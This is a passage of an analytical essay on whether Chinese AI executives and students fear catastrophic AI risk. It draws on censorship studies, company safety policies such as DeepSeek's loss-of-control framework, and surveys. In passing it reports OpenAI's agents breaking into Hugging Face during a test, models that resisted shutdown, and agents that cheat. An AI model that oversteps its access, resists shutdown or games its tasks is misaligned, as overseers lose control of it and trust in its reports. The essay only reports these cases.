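Events affected censorship much more. The researchers identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and worked out what set off each one. For each burst, they subtracted the percentage of posts that censors deleted outside bursts from the percentage deleted during it. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events linked to collective action, such as protests, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

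Censors removed posts even when they criticised no one. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many posts about it. On a website in the city of Wenzhou, they deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government also supported. The researchers think the censors did so because Chen had a record of organising people.

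Observation alone could not show what happened to posts that websites held back before publication, so the researchers ran an experiment, which *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts 2014) describes. Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 posts to 100 social media sites. Each account submitted one post that supported the government and one that criticised it, usually with one about a collective-action event and the other about an ordinary policy or scandal. The researchers chose at random which topic the supportive post covered, so a difference in censorship was unlikely to come from the site or the account.

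Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made almost no difference, even when it named Chinese leaders. The researchers also tested some borderline cases and found that censors did not target collective action that took place only online or outside mainland China. If that still holds, an executive who signs an international statement on AI is in less danger than one who asks his engineers to stop work.

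The experiment also showed that a single deletion is unreliable evidence. Automatic filters held back 40% of the submissions for review, and 63% of those never appeared, so the filters stopped about a quarter of everything the researchers wrote. The filters relied on keywords and, if anything, caught slightly more posts that praised the government than posts that attacked it. A keyword filter could not tell AI escaping human control from a riot getting out of control, because *shikong* can mean either.

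### Whether criticism is as safe as it looked

Officials may have asked for some of the criticism that survived. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many posts in the 2011 data coincided with campaigns in which the state invited comments on its proposals. Counting invited and uninvited criticism together would make censors look more tolerant than they were. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship orders, Gueorguiev and Malesky concluded that the original claim needed a "more conservative version", but they did not argue that collective action was unimportant.

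Random assignment does not answer this objection by itself. It balances the accounts and sites that receive each kind of post, but if the state was inviting comments on some of the policies in the experiment, criticism of those policies would still look safer than usual. The difference between invited and uninvited criticism also matters in practice for AI executives. Scholars who criticised the draft AI rules of April 2023 were answering a request for comments, while anyone who attacked the finished rules a year later could not claim to have been asked.

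*The Dilemma of Criticism* points out that three of the four collective-action events in the 2013 experiment also challenged the Party's rule, because they involved Tibet, Xinjiang or Ai Weiwei. The censors might have removed posts about them for that reason. Only the fourth, a protest by villagers in Fujian over land taken for a golf course, was mainly a complaint about local officials. But censors were also much more likely to remove posts about the villagers than posts about ordinary policies, so challenges to the Party's rule cannot explain the whole effect.

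To separate the two, *The Dilemma of Criticism* had about 60 Chinese media professionals rate invented news stories for political sensitivity on a seven-point scale. Changing a few key words varied how much a story threatened the Party's rule or how serious a failure of public services looked. Challenges to the Party raised the ratings, but complaints about poor services raised them only when the story also strongly challenged the Party. A journalist deciding whether to print an executive's interview makes a similar judgement, so the survey may be a better guide to whether the interview is printed than the deletion of anonymous posts.

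On this evidence, an executive could probably say that a city had let driverless taxis onto the roads before they were safe, but it would be much riskier to say that they were unsafe because one-party rule protects officials from criticism.

### Famous people and their own names

The posts in the 2013 experiment came from new, unknown accounts. A celebrity's post reaches millions of people, and the authorities can punish him in ways that data on deleted posts would not show. King and colleagues measured whether posts appeared and stayed online, so the same experiment in October 2020 might have found that Ma's speech was acceptable. Their 2011 study also could not detect threats, arrests or self-censorship, and they thought the discussions they could not observe were probably the ones that interested the government most. Neither study dealt with AI risk, and both are more than a decade old.

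*Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) comes closer to an executive's situation because it examines long articles by people writing under their own names. It uses the leaked database of a leading Chinese website for intellectuals, which contained 144,280 articles from 2000 to 2020. The website had removed 5,406 of them on the orders of state regulators. The censors tended to remove individual articles that contradicted basic national policies, official history or state-promoted values.

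The censors sometimes went further and removed everything a person had written. The main predictor was whether the writer had made derogatory attacks on the Party's supreme leaders. An insult from a known writer is an act of open defiance, and the censors apparently treated it as one, although the anonymous posts of 2013 had seemed to show that people could criticise leaders safely. The leaked database is a better guide than those posts to how censors would treat an executive, who nearly always speaks under his own name.

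Belonging to the political establishment had little or no effect on whether censors silenced someone completely, so a seat on an advisory body like the CPPCC might protect a member less than it seems to, at least if that member insulted the leadership. The writer's influence did not matter much either. But another study summarised in the article, by Gallagher and Miller, suggests that social media censors often target influential people, so it remains unclear whether fame in itself makes a speaker less safe.

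Calling for a halt to Chinese AI development would contradict national policy without insulting anyone. If officials treated such a call as they treated the articles in the database, they would remove the text but let the author keep publishing. But an executive has more to lose than a scholar, because officials could also pressure his company.

### How other people's punishments become lessons

Direct punishment is rare even in professions that often annoy the government. Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid write in *Amplifying Silence* (2012) that official penalties, imprisonment and violence affect far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers. They argue that the rest are kept in line partly by "control parables", stories about someone who went too far and what happened to him. Because the authorities seldom explain themselves, the people who tell these stories have to guess at the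 reason and draw their own moral.

People who see someone punished usually draw a broader lesson than the facts support. A lawyer whose colleague lost his licence after taking a political case might conclude that he should avoid that kind of case, or all political cases, or journalists as well. He can't test these conclusions without risking his own licence, so the most cautious one is the most attractive. If everyone he knows reasons the same way, they will all stay well short of the real limit, and nobody will discover where it is.

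Jack Ma's story works well as a control parable because the reason for his punishment is uncertain. An executive could take it as a warning against insulting financial regulators, speaking just before a share sale or being famous at all. Yaqiu Wang drew a broad lesson from it when she applied it to AI founders. An even broader lesson, from Wang Xing's poem, is that an executive may get into trouble for a meaning he didn't intend.

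Officials can benefit from uncertainty about the rules without having planned it. King and colleagues learned from interviews that website managers were often unsure exactly what the government required. They suggested that this uncertainty might be a means of control, because it is easier to keep people away from a "fuzzy line" than from a clear one. But some of it came from letting websites choose their own censorship methods, which encouraged them to invent better ones.

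Control parables make it harder to tell whether executives are silent out of fear or low concern. An executive who has absorbed Ma's story may never consider speaking about catastrophe, and so never decide to withhold an opinion. Asked why he is silent, he might sincerely say that the subject is not his concern, even though fear had produced the habit.

### What makes a warning dangerous

The cases and experiments involved different penalties, so any ranking of the dangers is approximate. The order below is the most likely one for a well-known executive, who has more to fear from trouble for his company than from a deleted post.

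| Feature, most dangerous first | Best evidence | What followed | Example in a warning about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the top leaders or attacking Party rule | Leaked database; journalists' ratings | Complete silencing of some authors | "One-party rule will lead to an AI disaster" |
| Publicly blaming national regulators | Ma's speech, though the cause is uncertain | Harm to his company | "The regulator's safety checks are worthless" |
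| Mobilising people offline | Observation in 2011; experiment in 2013 | Deletion, whether or not the post criticised the state | Asking engineers to walk out |
| Discussing a current domestic accident | Posts on self-driving crashes | Deletion | Blaming a Chinese model for deaths that week |
| Opposing national policy without insults | Leaked database | Deletion of the article | Asking China to stop training larger models |
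| Predicting catastrophe in general | Coverage of *AI 2027* | No visible penalty | "AI could wipe out humanity" |

In a ranking for ordinary users, mobilising people would be at or near the top, because it has the strongest experimental evidence. It is lower in this ranking mainly because executives seldom try to gather a crowd. An executive who did might be in more danger than Ma was, since he would have money, fame and thousands of employees.

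The order of the two middle rows is also uncertain. Bursts of discussion about ordinary news did not lead to more deletions in 2011, so discussing an accident is probably risky mainly when the accident makes people angry at someone or brings them together. Posts about self-driving crashes may have disappeared for that reason. If so, a quiet technical explanation of a crash would be safer than an appeal on behalf of the victims.

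These features are more sensitive in combination. Journalists rated complaints about poor services as more sensitive when the story also strongly challenged the Party. An executive who blamed a ministry for a fatal accident and invited the victims' families to a meeting would combine three of the features in the table. Zhou's 2023 forecasts had none of the first five features, because he named no Chinese culprit, organised nobody and supported the national policy of building AI.

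The timing of a warning could matter as much as its wording. So far, the best-known cases of AI agents escaping control have happened in tests, and a Chinese executive can discuss them as foreign news or technical problems. If a Chinese model caused deaths in China, a warning that was harmless a week earlier could sound like an accusation against the officials who had approved the model.

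## Company safety policies, surveys and private interviews as evidence of belief

If executives fear the consequences of speaking, their speeches are a poor guide to whether they worry about catastrophe. Surveys, private conversations with visitors and their companies' safety policies may be better guides. But a company may write a safety policy only because a regulator wants one, and a student may hide his fears from a pollster.

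### Signed commitments and unpublished tests

Zhipu, which Zhang Peng runs, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with such policies by December 2025, none of them Chinese.

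Zhang had signed the call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence only two months before that count. He was evidently willing to endorse a limit on everyone's future systems before his company had published limits on its own. Only 12 companies had published a policy, so at least eight of the 20 signatory companies had not. These included the French developer Mistral, so it would be unfair to treat this as a Chinese failing.

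In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments through AIIA, an industry alliance. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li describe the alliance as government-led in *Survey* (2024), their study of Chinese students' opinions about AI. A company might find it awkward to refuse a request from such a body, so its signature is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

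Some companies may also be more careful than they appear. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks". The article noted that Chinese companies did not announce the results of such tests. Later that year, the newsletter Transformer wrote in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the company did not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests for that model or kept them secret.

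Secrecy of this kind is common in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%), according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* ("Alibaba widely releases its Qwen4-Max AI model"). Three companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and the American company xAI, received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Anthropic came first partly because of its transparency, so a company that tests in secret would probably score worse than its precautions deserve.

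### What visitors to Shanghai heard

Private conversations might show what companies leave out of their publications. Several specialists from the Asia Society, an American non-profit, attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 and described their discussions in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". He reported that developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome.

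Graylin also heard developers define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work", rather than as something conscious or godlike. Developers who imagine AI as a very capable employee have less reason to fear for the human race. This supports the explanation that they have little concern about catastrophic risk, though Chen Deli of DeepSeek used a similar definition and still expected AI to destabilise society.

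The developers had a motive to sound more worried than they were. Graylin's contacts most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. An executive who wanted Americans to trust his company could have told them how much he feared runaway AI. Most apparently did not, which makes their lack of concern more believable. Their claim that American chip restrictions left them with too little computing power for safety tests deserves more suspicion, because it supported their case for getting more chips.

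Graylin does not name these people or say how many he spoke to. Speaking privately with a foreign visitor also carries some risk, so some of them may have repeated what they would say in public.

Paul Triolo attended the same conference and thought Chinese attention to loss of control was growing. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo mostly described research institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, while Graylin described companies. Graylin also noticed more interest in loss of control at some safety institutions. But Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could legally demand access to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models before release, so worried researchers there may have little influence on the companies.

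### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, less than five months after those conversations, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risks" from its models. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* ("DeepSeek releases policy on managing systemic AI risks", 2026) quotes the company's opening statement that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause such harm. DeepSeek focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

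DeepSeek uses "loss of control" to mean that people may become unable to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, as Liu Xiaojie explained for Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models will face stricter review before open release", 2026). The company adds that the danger depends not only on a model's abilities but also on how it tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people deploy it. For example, a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that tends to deceive them.

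DeepSeek lets people download the weights of its models, which makes misuse harder to prevent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. DeepSeek therefore assesses the two kinds of release separately, and says it will leave the filters off when it tests every model intended for download.

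It compares each model with other companies' models and gives the model one of three levels in each risk area. The conditions below come from Liu Xiaojie's account and ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* ("DeepSeek publishes document on controlling open-source AI risks").

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for letting people download it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | It passes the relevant safety evaluations |
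| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the best models in the world | DeepSeek analyses whether the model crosses "red lines", reduces the risks, tests it without filters and considers a staged release; an ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models in the world | DeepSeek shows and records an ample safety margin below the red lines; the ethics committee approves |

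DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with the release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, law, policy and product, and it can invite outside experts.

Comparing models in this way makes sense for cyberattacks, since a hacker gains little from a new model if he can already download one that is just as good. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a model that resists shutdown is dangerous even if a competitor's model does the same, and two such models are probably worse than one. A DeepSeek model could also drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if a competitor releases a stronger downloadable model.

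The three levels also apply to a model's release rather than its training, although DeepSeek presents the policy as covering a model's whole life. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which release conditions would not have prevented. Liu Xiaojie presents the policy as part of a wider trend towards stronger safety controls at AI companies. Her other examples are American. OpenAI had paused some internal training, and Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, but DeepSeek announced no comparable delay.

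### Why DeepSeek may have published it

DeepSeek may have changed its mind about loss of control after July. OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face only after the visitors had arrived in Shanghai, and the third official framework, which listed models that resisted shutdown, appeared in September. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*. But those attacks involved people misusing a model, so they were a reason to worry about cyberattacks rather than about AI escaping control.

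But DeepSeek had reportedly been testing for frontier risks since at least 2025, and its engineers had described agents that cheat. Some of its staff were probably concerned well before December. The policy may show a new willingness to publish rather than a new belief.

Chinese regulators had also given AI companies a reason to act. In October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft would also allow restrictions on the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. In early November China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

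Other Chinese developers announced safeguards at about the same time:

- Moonshot said in October that it had deliberately reduced the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks.
- Tencent said in November that it had limited cybersecurity training for its Hy4 model to defence. Its chief AI scientist said that month that models would soon be capable of real harm.
- Alibaba said on 16 November that it had removed material about offensive cyberattacks from the training data for Qwen4-Max and kept material about finding and fixing weaknesses, according to Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*.

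These safeguards closely match what the commerce ministry had proposed to restrict. A developer that mainly feared losing control of its models would probably have announced other measures, such as tests of whether the models resist shutdown. The match is not perfect, because Alibaba also added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It said internal tests had found no evidence that Qwen4-Max would make users much better at dangerous tasks. Zhipu had also reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before releasing the model in August, two months before the ministry's proposal.

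Alibaba also withheld Qwen4-Max's weights, although it had released those of earlier flagship models (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). This is weaker evidence of concern because Alibaba had a commercial reason to do it. The company charges for access to the model, and customers who cannot download it cannot run it elsewhere. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July that Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models was a business decision. Alibaba still plans to let people download smaller models from the same series.

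The proposed export ban explains less of DeepSeek's policy, because it does not explain why the company included loss of control. Other Chinese rules may have influenced how DeepSeek set up its committee, since the 2023 rules on ethics reviews of scientific research also call for at least seven members. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, so it had particular reason to follow official guidance.

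The policy's contents look more European. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a 2025 guide to complying with the EU's AI law, names four main systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and companies that follow it must consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. DeepSeek's summary is so similar that it was very probably based on the code or on something derived from it.

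A company with customers abroad has an obvious reason to borrow familiar safety rules. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories earned an increasing share of their revenue outside China, while text models brought in little at home. A European business choosing between models might want evidence that DeepSeek follows rules it recognizes. DeepSeek could still sincerely believe what it borrowed, but its policy would have included loss of control even if nobody at the company worried about it.

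So the policy should change our estimate of DeepSeek's concern only a little. Suppose a worried company in DeepSeek's position had a 90% chance of publishing it, and an unworried one had a 70% chance because of regulators and customers. Someone who was 50% confident that DeepSeek was worried should then become about 56% confident. These numbers are guesses, but the conclusion holds whenever an unworried company would be nearly as likely to publish as a worried one.

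A decision that hurts a company's business would be much better evidence of belief. DeepSeek has built its reputation on downloadable models and says it will keep releasing them, so withholding its best model over the risk of losing control of it would disappoint its users and help its competitors. Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will reliably keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

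### What students said about extinction and a pause

Surveys can reach many more people than a visitor can. In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited the students through online forums open only to members of each university and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

Eighty per cent of the students in Corvino and Li's survey agreed that AI would do more good than harm, higher than the 69% in KPMG's survey of the Chinese public. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. In an American poll by YouGov, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. This comparison is rough because the questions and the people surveyed differed.

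Survey questions about AI's overall benefit can miss people who fear catastrophe. Only 7.5% of the students thought AI would do more harm than good, so at least 9% of all the students thought it might threaten humanity but did not expect net harm. An executive could likewise praise AI sincerely in every speech and still think it might kill everyone.

The students were less worried than Americans on some questions but not all. When Corvino and Li asked the students about AI's effects on their daily lives, 49% had little or no worry, compared with 72% of American adults in another survey. In both countries, AI ranked last among possible causes of human extinction, behind dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

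The students were more divided about slowing down. When asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 35% said they would support it and 43% said they would not. In two American polls, between 51% and 61% supported a pause. No head of a large Chinese technology company is known to have endorsed one, so executives' public statements understate how much support for slowing down existed among young, educated Chinese people. Many of these students may go on to work in AI, though they had no company to protect when they answered.

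Half of the students thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than people. Tsinghua students were less likely to expect this than Peking University students, although they reported more familiarity with AI.

Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI had earlier surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields. According to Corvino and Li, 76% thought that "strong AI", a term that included superintelligence, was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. A researcher who thinks dangerous AI is decades away has little reason to warn about it now. But the centre published these results by May 2023, and people may have revised their forecasts since. Nobody appears to have published a comparable recent survey of engineers at Chinese AI companies.

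Corvino and Li warn that some students may have hidden their real opinions. The answers were anonymous, but the students had to provide their WeChat IDs to receive payment. On two questions with political implications, most students gave answers that matched government preferences: 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

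On the other hand, when the students ranked the risks of AI, about 27% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. Criticizing surveillance seems more likely to offend the Chinese government than worrying about runaway AI. Students willing to name surveillance probably had little reason to hide a fear of extinction, though some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies rather than the state.

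### Hidden opinions and the list experiment

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It goes further than self-censorship. An executive who wants AI development to slow down is censoring himself if he says nothing, but he is falsifying his preference if he tells reporters that China should speed up.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran explains how pretending to agree with an accepted opinion can spread. Each person who does it makes the opinion look more popular, which adds to the pressure on everyone else. When a few people say what they think, others may feel safe enough to join them, and public opinion can appear to change quickly.

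The safety announcements by Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek between October and December 2026 could have been a change of this kind, with each company making it easier for the next. But the first three mainly dealt with cyberattacks, just as the government was proposing to restrict them, so regulation is a simpler explanation. A company can also pretend to be more worried than it is, because regulators and foreign customers want to see concern.

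Researchers can use a list experiment to learn how common a hidden opinion is without learning who holds it. They divide people at random into two groups and show one group a few harmless statements, such as "I often use AI to translate". The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I fear that AI will cause human extinction". Each person reports how many statements are true of them without saying which. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any difference in their average counts should come from the sensitive statement.

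Suppose the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.7. The difference is 0.3, so about 30% of people fear extinction. If only 17% say so when asked directly, about 13% are hiding their fear. The method works badly if many people agree with every statement on the list, because their count then reveals that they fear extinction.

In a 2019 study, *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four list experiments on support for the government in China and compared the results with direct questions. On each measure, support was about 25 percentage points higher when they asked directly. Many people who opposed or doubted the government were apparently unwilling to say so, even in an online survey.

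This result may not apply to the student survey, because a question about AI and extinction has no obviously safe answer, unlike a question about supporting the government. Chinese officials have themselves warned about losing control of AI, so a cautious student might guess that he should sound worried. If another 25% of the students were hiding a fear of extinction, the true figure would be 42%, close to the American 44%. But the hidden share could be much smaller, and some students might even exaggerate their fear.

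Executives might hide more than students do. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy and urban people, and executives are usually both, with companies to lose as well. An executive might answer honestly when asked about extinction but hide his opinion on whether Chinese policy was making it more likely. A useful experiment would put a statement about each in its own list, to find out which one people were afraid to admit they believed.

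Even a well-designed list experiment would work poorly on executives because there are too few of them. If people's counts had a standard deviation of about 0.9, an experiment with 500 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 20 executives in each group, the margin would be about 56 points, so the researchers could not distinguish widespread hidden fear from none.
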